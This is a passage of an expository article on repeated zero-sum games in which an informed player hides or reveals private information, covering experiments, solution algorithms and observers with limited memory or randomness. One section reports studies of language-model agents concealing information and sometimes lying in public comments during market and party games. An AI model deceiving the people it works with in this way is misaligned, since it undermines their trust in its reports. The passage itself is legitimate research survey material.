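| | Bottom | 9, 3, 0 | 3, 9, 6 |
| Full-use | Top | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Each round had 10 points available, or 9 in the hinting game, and the uninformed player got whatever the informed player did not. In all three games, the fitting row is Top in state a and Bottom in state b. In a single round, the fitting row never gives the informed player fewer points than the other row.

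The two states were equally likely. Each pair played 20 games, four of each length from one to five rounds, and nobody changed partner or role. Players saw each other's choices after every round but learned the state and their payoffs only when the game ended. The experimenters then picked three games at random and paid each subject one euro per point of their average score in those games.

Thirty-three pairs played the hiding game, 11 played the hinting game and 12 played the full-use game. Another 23 pairs played the hiding game without either player knowing the state, which shows how people play when they have nothing to hide.

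### What the informed players earned

The table gives player 1's average payoff per round, with the theoretical value in brackets.

| Game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 4.62 (5) | 3.14 (3.75) | 3.53 (3.33) | 3.09 (3.21) | 2.65 (3.07) |
| Hiding, nobody informed | 2.19 (2.5) | 2.50 (2.5) | 2.85 (2.5) | 2.47 (2.5) | 2.10 (2.5) |
| Hinting | 5.52 (6) | 5.22 (4.5) | 4.45 (4.5) | 4.60 (4.5) | 4.75 (4.5) |
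| Full-use | 4.71 (5) | 4.65 (4.5) | 4.40 (4.33) | 4.36 (4.25) | 4.21 (4.20) |

At the 5 percent significance level, the informed players' earnings differ from the theory in three of the fifteen cases. They earned less than predicted in the two-round hiding game and the one-round hinting game, and more than predicted in the two-round hinting game. These figures come from the 2011 working paper, which concludes that the value of information matches the theory in most instances. The abstract of the 2013 journal article is more cautious, saying that the value "does not always coincide" with the prediction but that, as predicted, knowledge never hurts and is worth less in longer games.

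Luck makes the hiding game hard to measure. In a one-round game, an informed player who follows the state gets 10 or 0, depending on the other player's guess. The standard deviation of the pairs' averages over four such games was 2.56 points, and four coin tosses with the same payoffs would produce 2.5. Even with 33 pairs, the average for the five-round game is accurate only to within about 0.44 points. That is enough to show that informed players did much better than the 1.0 they would have earned by following the state from the start against a perfect opponent, but not to test whether they should leak a little information before the last round. Leaking raises the value only from 3.00 to 3.07, and detecting that difference would take more than a thousand pairs.

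It's also unclear whether private information still helped over five rounds. The informed players averaged 2.65, significantly more than the uninformed players' 2.10, but not significantly more than the 2.5 that tossing a coin guarantees. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the uninformed players' poor results.

### Hiding too little

Play departed most clearly from the theory in the informed players' choice of rows in the hiding game. The table shows how often they played the fitting row, by the number of rounds remaining.

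| Length of game | 4 to come | 3 to come | 2 to come | 1 to come | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | | | | | 97% |
| 2 rounds | | | | 89% | 98% |
| 3 rounds | | | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 4 rounds | | 73% | 73% | 89% | 98% |
| 5 rounds | 58% | 71% | 74% | 85% | 98% |

Under the optimal strategies in the working paper, an informed player chooses the fitting row 50 to 57 percent of the time before the last round and always in the last round. Players who didn't know the state chose it 43 to 57 percent of the time. Informed players used their knowledge too much in almost every round before the last. The exception is the first round of the five-round game, where they chose the fitting row 58 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from 50 percent.

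The percentages in each column are close to one another, so the number of rounds left mattered, not the length of the game. Subjects leaked less when they had more to lose by it. They also had no difficulty using their knowledge when they should, playing the fitting row at least 94 percent of the time in every round of the full-use game.

We can estimate how many points an informed player loses by leaking in the two-round game. A player who chooses the fitting row 89 percent of the time in the first round earns about 4.5 points in that round, but only about 1.1 in the second if the opponent draws the right conclusion from the row. That averages 2.8 points per round, compared with 3.75 for the best strategy. Subjects averaged 3.14, possibly because their opponents made mistakes too, although the difference from 2.8 is small enough to be chance. They fell 0.61 points short of the best strategy,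 which was worth about 60 cents at most, so they had little financial reason to think harder.

In the hinting game, the results look closer to the theory. In games of three or more rounds, informed players chose the fitting row about 65 to 90 percent of the time before the last round, and the theoretical rate is 75 percent. But this average doesn't show that they gave the hint properly, because the strategy that guarantees 4.5 is to draw a row once and keep to it. Many informed players did not keep to one row, since the working paper's counts imply that in 94 of the 264 cases where an uninformed player had already seen at least two rows, those rows included both Top and Bottom.

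### How well opponents used the leaks

Uninformed players in the hiding game learned from what they saw. They averaged 7.8 of the 10 points in the next round if the informed player had mostly chosen the fitting row, and 4.0 if the informed player had mostly chosen the other row. They also paid attention to consistency. When the last row was the fitting one, they averaged 8.5 points if all the earlier rows had been too, and 6.2 if the record was evenly mixed. Following the rows could mislead them, but records made up mostly of fitting rows were more than five times as common as misleading ones.

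Uninformed subjects still missed some opportunities. In the full-use game, an uninformed player who has seen only rows that fit one state can be nearly certain of that state. The correct column then earns 6 and the wrong one 4. Subjects averaged 5.85, so they chose the correct column about nine times in ten.

Subjects had more trouble with the last round of the hinting game. The uninformed player should play Right at the start but not at the end, when the informed player has no reason to hold back. If the earlier rows have made one state 75 percent likely, the uninformed player loses 6 points by choosing Right, but only 4.5 on average by betting on the likelier state. Right loses more because the informed player will choose the row that fits the true state. Subjects still chose Right in 34 to 39 percent of last rounds, which helps explain why informed players earned 5.22 in the two-round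 game instead of 4.5.

Average earnings can therefore be close to the theoretical value even when both players make mistakes. The informed player reveals too much, but the uninformed player doesn't take full advantage, so the two mistakes partly cancel out. The theoretical value is calculated for an opponent who makes the best possible reply, and few of these subjects faced one.

Playing 20 games with the same partner may have affected both mistakes. Because the uninformed players learned the state after every game, they could find out how often their partner's choice of rows revealed it. That brings the experiment closer to the theory, in which player 2 may know player 1's strategy. But an informed player could build trust over ten games and abuse it in the eleventh. In theory, neither player can gain from this, since each game has a new state and the players' interests are opposed. Jacquemet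 and Koessler did not test changing partners, so their results don't show how much the uninformed players relied on knowing their partner.

The games were also too short to test the long-run theory directly. If an informed player chose the fitting row with 58 percent probability in each of 100 rounds, an opponent who counted the rows could identify the state about 95 percent of the time, even though the player would seem to be hiding it well. Five rounds are too few to show whether people would notice this danger. All the games also began with equally likely states, so they could not test how the best use of knowledge changes with the prior.

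In *Does it Pay to Know More in Games of Incomplete Information?*, Nikolaychuk (2012) had 124 subjects play longer games, of 50 rounds each, against computer programs. Subjects who knew the payoff table earned significantly more than those who did not in two games that reward coordination, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating. Because the games were not zero-sum and players saw only their own payoffs, not their opponent's actions, the experiment tested whether people can use an advantage over many rounds, but not whether they can hide it.

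### Why people leak

Nick Feltovich had already studied the two-round hiding game in *Equilibrium and reinforcement learning in private-information games* (1999) and *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games* (2000). Jacquemet and Koessler report that his informed subjects also used their knowledge too much and earned less than the theory predicts. This suggested that people might do worse with private information than without it in longer games. The Strasbourg subjects did not do worse, because they revealed less at the start of longer games.

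In the second paper, Feltovich compared equilibrium play with two kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, people repeat choices that have worked well. In belief-based learning, they use past play to predict what their opponents will do. Both fitted the data better than equilibrium on almost every measure, and neither was consistently better than the other. Play tended to circle the equilibrium instead of moving towards it.

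Such a cycle could arise in the two-round hiding game. If most informed players follow the state in the first round, their opponents learn to infer the state from the row played in that round. An informed player can then open with the wrong row, earning nothing in the first round and 10 in the second. If enough players do this, opponents stop relying on the first-round row, and following the state in both rounds becomes profitable again.

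Another possible explanation is that informed players underestimate how much others will infer from their actions. *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (Lee, 2023) provides evidence against this from a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. The seeker gains by choosing the hider's location, and can sometimes see it. The hider decides after the first stage whether to continue, so a seeker who can see the hider may do better by missing on purpose in the first stage and waiting for the second. Many seekers failed to do this and lost money as a result, even though they predicted the hiders' suspicions largely correctly. They improved only moderately with experience. The hiders mostly made the best response.

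People also seem able to imagine what they would do without the knowledge. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, gave 1,001 people the solutions to games of Battleship or Hangman and paid them to play as if they didn't know them. In Battleship, where players search a grid for hidden ships, they took 15.8 guesses on average when pretending and 16.1 when playing normally. Twenty of the 500 Battleship players found every ship without a miss when asked to pretend. In Hangman, where players guess the letters of a hidden word, they overdid it slightly, making 2.8 wrong guesses on average when pretending and 1.9 when playing normally. Other participants who watched replays couldn't tell who was pretending, although statistical analysis found signs of overacting.

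These people had no reason to use what they knew, because their bonus depended only on seeming ignorant. In the hiding game, seeming ignorant should be easier, since a coin toss is enough, but the player has to give up points now to earn more later. Comparing the two experiments suggests that people find it harder to resist the immediate gain than to act convincingly. But no one has tested this directly by changing only the size of the immediate gain in the same game.

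People sometimes reveal too little. In a labour-market experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), workers could pay to reveal their productivity, and they did so less often than theory predicts. Their choices matched the theory better when they should have concealed it. Revealing had an immediate cost in this experiment but brought an immediate gain in the hiding game, so in both cases subjects leaned towards the choice with the better immediate payoff. Benndorf and colleagues show that their result also fits another explanation, that people think only a few steps ahead about how others will reason.

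## Can algorithms work out how much to reveal?

The Strasbourg games had at most five rounds and only two states, so the experimenters could compare their subjects with an exact solution. In larger games, the recursive formula for v_n quickly becomes unmanageable because it requires the value at each of infinitely many beliefs. A computer can store the function if its graph is made of a few straight pieces, but the number of pieces grows with the number of rounds. In the hiding game, v_1 has 2 pieces, v_2 has 4, v_3 has 7 and v_4 has 14.

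The long-run value cav u(p) can be computed without the recursion, because it depends only on u. But u can have several peaks, so a search that improves a split in small steps may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. A method that produces only rational numbers also can't solve every game exactly, because Aumann and Maschler found one in which player 1's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities.

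### A grid of beliefs

*Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) gave the first algorithm for the standard model with endless repetition. It rescales payoffs to between 0 and 1, then finds player 1's best split to within a chosen error ε.

1. Cover the beliefs with a grid on which every probability is a multiple of 1/C, where C is 1/ε rounded up.
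2. Calculate u at each grid point by solving the average game there. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.
3. Choose weights for the grid points that average to the prior and make the weighted average of u as large as possible.

The original problem is hard partly because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown posteriors. The grid fixes the posteriors in advance, so step 3 is also a linear program. Player 1 then uses the splitting lemma to produce the chosen posteriors. The computed value never exceeds the true value, because player 1 can carry out any split on the grid.

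In the hinting game, a grid with spacing 1/4 contains the ideal posteriors, 1/4 and 3/4, so the algorithm returns the exact value, 1. A grid with spacing 1/10 contains neither, and the algorithm returns 0.8. The payoffs in that game span six points, which makes the guaranteed bound on the error 0.6, well above the actual error of 0.2.

The proof moves each ideal posterior to the nearest grid point, but the moved posteriors may no longer average to the prior. Splitting each ideal posterior among the grid points around it instead fixes this, although with four or more states the grid may then have to be somewhat finer.

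For a fixed number of states, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and with 1/ε. Adding states increases the computing time much more. With a spacing of 1/100, the number of average games to solve is as follows.

| States | Average games to solve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion |

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in every game. Finding the best split is the same problem as choosing a public signal about the state that gives player 1 the highest value in a single round. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) proves that no algorithm can solve this problem exactly in polynomial time if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no algorithm can quickly find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

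*Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) extends this to approximate solutions. It constructs games that always have a signal worth at least 0.99, but an efficient method for finding one worth 0.97 would also reveal the hidden group. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard, and lying is even harder* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. All these results concern worst cases as the number of states grows, so they don't show that games with two or three states are hard.

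### An allowance for each state

Gilpin and Sandholm use Blackwell's approachability method for player 2, with targets taken from the computed cav u. This is enough for the long-run average payoff, but in a short or discounted game player 2 can do better by using the dual game, which Bernard De Meyer introduced in 1996.

In the dual game, player 1 chooses the state itself, and each state k carries a bonus w_k, which may be negative. If V(p) is the value of the original game and D(w) the value of the dual game, then

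D(w) = max over p of [V(p) + p₁w₁ + … + p_Kw_K],

V(p) = min over w of [D(w) − p₁w₁ − … − p_Kw_K].

If w is the list that gives the minimum in the second line, player 2's optimal strategy in the dual game is also optimal in the original game. Li and Shamma (2017) show in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* that each w_k is the negative of the most player 2 could lose in state k under its optimal strategy. We can think of this maximum loss as an allowance from which player 2 deducts its expected loss after each round.

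The two-round hiding game with equally likely states has a total value of 3/4. Player 2 starts with an allowance of 3/4 for each state and tosses a fair coin in the first round. If player 1 plays Top, player 2's expected loss is 1/2 in state a and 0 in state b, which leaves allowances of 1/4 and 3/4. In the second round, player 2 must play Left with probability at most 1/4 to stay within the allowance for state a, and Right with probability at most 3/4 to stay within the allowance for state b, so it plays Left with probability exactly 1/4. If player 1 plays Bottom in the first round, player 2 plays Left with probability 3/4 in the second. Player 2's expected total loss is at most 3/4 in either state, whatever player 1 does.

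The allowances also help player 2 choose a move when its belief doesn't settle the choice. Player 1's best strategy reveals nothing in the first round, so against it player 2's belief stays at 1/2 and both columns seem equally good in the second round. But player 2 must still favour Right after Top, because otherwise player 1 could gain by following the state in both rounds.

Li and Shamma also show that neither player needs to remember player 2's past actions, which makes the calculation smaller. In their example, a network has two channels, one with a capacity of 3 and the other with a capacity of 1, and only the network's operator knows which is which. In each round the operator picks a channel, and an attacker either blocks one channel at a cost of 1 or only watches, at no cost. The operator's payoff is the capacity it gets to use plus the attacker's cost.

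With equally likely states and three rounds, the total value is 6.57. Always using the better channel in the first round would earn the operator at most 5.83, because the attacker would then know the state. Hiding the state until the last round would earn 6.5. The optimal operator uses the better channel about 64 percent of the time in the first round. In the last round it always uses that channel, unless it used it in both earlier rounds. The attacker is then about 84 percent sure of the state, and the operator uses the better channel only 40 percent of the time.

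The operator's linear program for three rounds has 35 variables. By the same count, ten rounds need 5,115 variables and 20 rounds about 5.2 million, so the method suits short games. For endless games with discounting, Li and Shamma solve a shortened game and apply its first move again in each round. The error in the shortened game's value is at most (1 − λ)^N times the largest possible value, where N is the number of rounds kept and λ is the weight on the first round. With their λ of 0.7, four rounds bring this bound below 1 percent of the largest possible value. For more patient players, with λ = 0.01, it would take 459 rounds, far too many for the linear program. The grid method is therefore more practical for patient players, as long as there are few states.

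### Searching only the beliefs that matter

In many contests, the players' moves change the hidden fact, such as a fugitive's position. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) presents the first algorithm for discounted pursuit games with no time limit in which the evader sees everything and the pursuers don't see the evader. Its value functions depend only on where the pursuers are and what they believe about the evader's position, so the pursuers don't need to store the whole history of moves.

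*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a solver for the wider class of games with one fully informed player. The solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at every belief, and narrows the gap between them by solving a series of single-round games. Unlike a uniform grid, it can concentrate on beliefs that might arise from the starting point. In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022), Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues extended this kind of search to zero-sum games in which neither player need be fully informed, and proved that it gets within any chosen error of the game's value in finite time. Work continues, with new solvers in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026).

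In 2020 Noam Brown and colleagues developed a related method for poker. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of public beliefs, which are the probabilities of each player's possible hands given the public actions and the strategies in use. Their program searched a few moves ahead from the current public belief and used the network to evaluate the positions it reached. Other researchers have since turned to methods without search, which gradually adjust a strategy by playing many games. Recent studies found that even general-purpose learning methods of this kind can work well in games with hidden information if researchers tune them carefully.

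### Hiding a play in football

*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which players move continuously, for example by choosing how fast and in which direction to accelerate. Each player can therefore choose from infinitely many actions, but an optimal split never needs more posteriors than there are states. Under the paper's assumptions, player 1 needs only one action for each posterior. With two states, player 1 therefore needs to randomise between at most two actions at any moment, while player 2's strategy, calculated through the dual game, needs at most three.

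Their largest example is a simplified American football play with 22 players and ten time steps. The offence knows whether it will run with the ball or throw it, but the defence doesn't. If each player could choose from only ten values for each direction of acceleration, an ordinary game tree would have 10^440 paths. With two actions per step, the offence has 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Computing the strategies took 30 minutes on a laptop. In these strategies, the offence hides its choice for half a second, compared with about one second in a coaching analysis.

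The half-second delay differs from the standard model, where player 1 can reveal all it needs to at the start. In football, the players' positions change during the play, and so does the gain from revealing information. This is clearer in a simpler race, where two players try to get close to a target and only player 1 knows which of two places it is in. In the exact solution, player 1 heads for the average of the two places for 0.5 seconds and then turns towards the true target. The computed strategy turned after an average of 0.60 seconds over 50 trials.

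*State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) used an earlier method that still relied on a grid of 101 beliefs. The newer method can also be slow when computing a strategy for every starting position and belief. For the race with 16 time steps, this took 46 hours on a powerful graphics processor, or 18 hours with a technique that starts with a rough solution and corrects it using coarser time steps. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) develops a faster solver for races like this one, where motion follows linear equations and costs are quadratic.

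Ghimire and colleagues also tested general-purpose learning methods on the race. Two, PPO and MMD, failed to find player 1's strategy even in a version with only one step, where player 1 should go straight to its target. A third, R-NaD, did better. The researchers suspect that PPO and MMD have trouble with solutions that put all the probability on a few actions. When they built the limit on the number of actions into the strategy, the same kind of learning became accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the standard learners had to choose from 100 fixed accelerations while the modified ones could choose any.

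The limit on the number of actions also holds only if player 1 can control player 2's belief precisely. If chance affects the players' movements or what they see, the method gives only a bound on the value.

### Language models with something to hide

No one seems to have published a test of a language model as the informed player in an Aumann–Maschler game, so it is unknown whether such a model would hide its information in the early rounds of the hiding game, or draw a row once and keep playing it in the hinting game. Researchers have tested language models in other games with private information.

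The closest study is *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), which uses a party game called The Chameleon. All the players except one, the chameleon, know a secret word. To identify the chameleon, the informed players must show that they know the word, but not so clearly that the chameleon can guess it. In tests with GPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, the informed players identified the chameleon but failed to protect the word. They won far less often than even trivial strategies would have.

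Like people in the hiding game, the models revealed too much, but perhaps for a different reason. The Strasbourg subjects gained points immediately by using what they knew, while a player in The Chameleon must say something informative to avoid suspicion. The models might have misjudged how much a word would reveal to the chameleon, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a game with two rows and known payoffs.

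*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) has evidence on when language-model agents reveal private information. The agents trade in a market over several rounds. Each has a private signal about the asset's value and writes both private and public comments. The study measures how much an agent holds back by comparing the two kinds of comment, and another language model judges whether the public comment reveals the signal, avoids it or states the opposite. The agents were most guarded and deceptive in the first round. More intelligent agents lied less but held back slightly more.

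An informed player with a known deadline should also reveal least at the start, so this pattern is in the predicted direction. But it doesn't show that the agents were planning around the deadline. The agents could write anything without changing their trades, whereas player 1 in the standard model reveals information only through actions that affect its payoff.

Two other designs come closer to repeated play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has models play matrix games for many rounds against a fixed opponent, as well as a form of poker and The Chameleon. It traces their difficulties to weak links between what they observe, what they believe and what they do. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each agent plans a move in private, announces a move in public and then chooses its actual move. Agents also rate each other's trustworthiness and carry those ratings into later rounds.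 The design can distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind, but the agents hide their intentions rather than a fact about the payoffs.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used in simple ways often do badly in negotiations, poker and auctions with hidden information, but do much better when researchers guide their reasoning step by step.

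A direct test would be simple, since a model can play the hiding game thousands of times and there are no human subjects to pay. In the first of four rounds, for example, player 1 should choose the fitting row with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, and about 400 independent games would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

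## Does a more capable observer make concealment worthless?

In the proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem, player 2 knows player 1's strategy and reasons from it without error, so player 2 is already more capable than any real observer. Player 1 still earns cav u(p) in the long run, so a cleverer observer who sees only the same actions cannot reduce this payoff.

### What perfect inference takes away

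We can measure the effect of inference by comparing this ideal player 2 with a naive one that never updates. The naive player ignores the rows and plays its best one-shot strategy at the prior in every round. Player 1 can then follow the state forever and earn the one-shot value each time. With equally likely states, player 1's long-run averages are as follows.

| Game | Player 2 never updates | Player 2 infers perfectly | Player 1 doesn't know the state either |
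|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Hiding game | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Hinting game | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zamir's game | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect inference halves player 1's payoff in the hiding and hinting games. It changes nothing in the open game, where revealing the state does no harm. In Zamir's game, it reduces player 1's long-run average payoff to zero.

In all four games, player 1 would earn 0 per round if player 2 knew the state, so the middle column also gives the value of concealment against an ideal observer. That value is 1/4 in the hiding game, 1 in the hinting game and 0 in the other two. In the hiding game, player 1 benefits from player 2's ignorance even though it gains nothing from knowing the state.

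Player 2 doesn't need to be very good at inference to have this effect. Suppose player 1 always follows the state, and player 2 reads the rows well enough to choose the right column in a share g of the rounds. Player 1 then earns 1 − g in the hiding game and 4(1 − g) in the hinting game, which beats the safe strategy in each game only if g is below 3/4. Once player 2 is right three times out of four, player 1 should switch to the safe strategy, and further improvement in player 2's reading doesn't reduce player 1's payoff. The Strasbourg subjects were probably good enough. After an unbroken run of fitting rows, they kept 8.5 of the 10 points in the next round, compared with the 7.5 they could expect against a coin tosser.

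A more capable observer punishes mistakes more severely. In the hiding game, an observer who counts how often each row is played can identify the state even if the informed player chooses the fitting row only 52 percent of the time, although this takes about 1,700 rounds.

### Seeing more

Getting better signals is different from making better inferences from the same signals. Suppose player 2 receives a finer signal, from which it could work out the old one. Any play that reveals nothing through the new signal also reveals nothing through the old one, but the reverse need not hold. Player 1 may therefore have fewer ways to play without revealing information. Since u is the most player 1 can earn from such play, the finer signal can only lower u or leave it unchanged at each belief, and the same is true of cav u.

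The difference shows in the variant of the hiding game with a lamp, whose colours let player 1 follow the state without revealing it. When the states are equally likely, player 1's long-run average payoff depends on player 2's signals and inference as follows.

| What player 2 sees | Player 2 never updates | Player 2 infers perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The rows | 1/2 | 1/4 |
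| The rows and, now and then, the state | 1/2 | 0 |

Perfect inference gains nothing from the lamp, and better signals gain nothing for a player 2 that never updates.

In the bottom row of the table, player 1 cannot avoid revealing information, because player 2 will eventually see the state whatever player 1 does. Renault's convention is to set u to minus infinity at beliefs where player 1 cannot avoid this. The graph of cav u is then the straight line between its two endpoints, where player 2 is certain of the state, so player 1 earns only what it would get after full revelation.

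This result concerns the long run, and rare inspections take time to work. Suppose player 2 in the ordinary hiding game has a 1 percent chance of seeing the state after each round. This takes 100 rounds on average, and player 1 can earn 1/4 per round until then, for a total of about 25. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, that is only 0.0025 per round.

Seeing the payoffs has the same effect as an inspection, because the payoffs in the hiding game reveal the state no matter how player 1 plays. The long-run value then falls from 1/4 to 0.

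A single inspection before the game changes the prior instead of the signals. Suppose two states are equally likely, the inspection raises player 2's belief in one or the other, and player 1 sees the result.

| Player 2's belief in the likelier state | Hiding game: cav u | Hinting game: cav u |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no inspection) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

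In the hinting game, player 2 gains nothing from an inspection that leaves it only 75 percent sure. Player 1 would have revealed that much anyway, and now gives no hint.

Records of past play matter when a capable observer replaces a naive one. If player 1 follows the state in the hiding game, it earns 1/2 per round until an ideal observer arrives and reads the record, and 0 per round after that. Hiding from the start would earn 1/4 per round throughout, so following the state is better only if the naive observer stays for more than half of the game. The same is true in the hinting game, where the corresponding payoffs are 2, 0 and 1. Without a record, player 1 could use its knowledge freely at first, then start hiding, or give its hint, when the new observer arrived.

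### Limited memory

So far both players have had unlimited memory and computing power. Research on weaker players mostly omits the hidden state and covers how well a player can hide its own pattern of play. This is relevant to concealment because player 1's moves in the hiding game must look like fair coin flips, which a machine with limited memory can only imitate.

A common model of such a player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal settings. The current setting determines its action, and the opponent's action determines the next setting. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, states a theorem of Ben-Porath for zero-sum games whose payoffs both players know. When n is large, a machine facing a randomly chosen machine with n settings gains almost nothing from being larger, even a thousand times larger, unless its number of settings grows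 exponentially with n.

Makarov studies odds and evens, in which one player wins if two numbers match and the other wins if they differ. He proves that a machine can beat every machine with n settings, losing only a finite number of rounds, if its own number of settings is about 2ⁿ times some power of n. A machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ settings cannot do this. For n = 50, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

The simplest way to build the larger machine is by guess and check. It plays the best reply to the first machine on a list of all possible opponents, and when it loses a round, it moves on to the next machine on the list. Makarov shortens the list by noticing that the larger machine needs to predict its opponent's moves only while the opponent keeps losing. For n = 10, there are about 10²⁴ descriptions of possible opponents but at most 20,480 losing patterns.

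With three players, limited memory can make an observer worse off than in a single round. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) gives an example in which two partners and an observer each choose one of two sides, and the observer loses 1 if all three match. The observer loses 1/4 on average if the partners toss separate coins, but 1/2 if they always match each other in a way it can't predict.

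An observer who remembers everything can hold its loss to 1/4, because the partners' next moves are independent given the whole history. An observer who remembers only the last m rounds may not be able to, because the partners can repeat a sequence of matching moves that is longer than its memory. Each match then looks like a coincidence to the observer.

Bavly and Peretz prove that the partners' hidden coordination is at most proportional to the number of rounds they remember divided by the number the observer remembers. When all the memories are long, their bound limits the observer's average loss in this game to 0.46 if it remembers ten times as many rounds as the partners, 0.32 if it remembers 100 times as many, and 0.26 if it remembers 10,000 times as many. Peretz (2013) had shown in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* that in some games the observer does worse than in a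 single round even if all three have equal memories.

The observer can extend its memory by encoding notes about the past in its own moves. The partners see those moves too, and could use the information in them to coordinate. In Bavly and Peretz's proof, the observer's strategy therefore has to use its longer memory without revealing what it remembers.

Neyman and Bavly (2014) show in *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* that strong players can coordinate the moves of weak ones while hiding this coordination from an opponent of intermediate strength. The opponent may therefore miss a pattern among players weaker than itself.

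### Coins that are not quite random

People are bad at producing random sequences, and a machine may have only a limited supply of random bits, the equivalent of fair coin tosses. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study a game with the same rules as odds and evens, in which the loser pays the winner 1. They show that a player with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds loses at least γ per round on average to an observer with unlimited computing power.

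When player 1 ignores the state, the hiding game is the same game with payoffs on a different scale, and player 1 can average at most (1 − γ)/4. With 80 random bits for 100 rounds, the limit is 0.20 instead of 0.25. The observer in the proof lists every sequence of moves that the bits could produce, about 10²⁴ here. After each round it crosses out the sequences that don't fit the moves so far, then predicts the next move that appears in most of the remaining sequences.

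Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to all two-player zero-sum games that require randomising. They also report a theorem of Neyman and Okada that uses concavification again, but over randomness instead of belief. Let U(γ) be the most a player can guarantee in one round using a strategy with at most γ bits of entropy. With an average of γ bits per round over a long game, the player can guarantee cav U(γ) and no more.

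For example, player 1 in the hiding game could use 0.8 bits per round by tossing a biased coin that shows Top 76 percent of the time, but this guarantees only 0.12 per round. Player 1 does better by tossing a fair coin in 80 of every 100 rounds and playing predictably in the other 20, which guarantees 0.20 per round.

Player 1 needs far less randomness in the hinting game. It draws its row once, with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and then repeats it. Two fair coin tosses are enough for a game of any length, so player 1 can conceal part of what it knows even if it cannot keep randomising.

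The observer's list of 10²⁴ sequences is far too long for any practical computer, and cryptographers rely on similar limits. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient observer can distinguish from coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow study games in which both players' computing time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds. They prove that a small supply of random bits is then enough for an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist.

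If no secure pseudorandom generator existed, an efficient observer could learn enough about the seed to predict some of the later moves. Hubáček and colleagues prove that the observer would gain from these predictions in almost any game of this kind, though they leave open how much. Greater computing power can therefore undo concealment that relies on a pseudorandom generator, but not concealment that relies on true coin tosses.

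### A state the observer never considered

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose player 2 in the hiding game has never thought of state a, and so takes state b for granted. It plays Left in every round, because it loses nothing by playing Left in state b. If the state is actually a, player 1 plays Top and earns 1 every round. Player 2 sees nothing odd, since it believes that every row yields 0 against Left. Better inference would not help, because the states player 2 reasons about don't include a.

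Adding the state to the list may not help much either. If player 2 assigns a probability of 1 percent to state a, its safe strategy protects it mainly in state b and lets player 1 average up to 0.98 in state a. Having listed the state helps when other evidence arrives, because a belief of zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence. An inspection result that is ten times as likely in state a as in state b raises a belief of 1 percent to 9 percent, a second such result raises it to 50 percent, and a third raises it to 91 percent.

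An action that the opponent has never thought of is harder to keep secret than a state. In an example from *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), one player doesn't know that the opponent has a certain move. Given what this player knows, one of its own actions is best whatever it expects the opponent to do. The opponent responds with the unknown move and gets 10, while the unaware player gets 0. But the unaware player has now seen the move, so the next game is different because both players know about it. The paper argues that the first outcome cannot be an equilibrium, in the sense of a settled way of playing, because reaching it removes the ignorance it depends on.

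Bayes' rule cannot be applied after such a surprise, because it divides by the probability of what happened, which the observer had set at zero. To learn from the surprise, the observer has to rebuild its model.

### Observers who don't know the tables

Player 1's strategy guarantees cav u(p) whatever player 2 does, so player 1's side of the theorem holds even if player 2 knows less than the theory assumes. This matters because real observers know neither the payoff tables nor the full list of states. Player 1 does need to know the tables and the probabilities of the states.

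Player 1 also needs to know what player 2 can see. If player 1 in the lamp game relies on the lamp and follows the state while player 2 is secretly watching the rows, player 1 earns 0 after the first round. It could have guaranteed 1/4 by assuming that the rows were visible. Overestimating how well player 2 sees can make player 1 too cautious, but the guarantee still holds.

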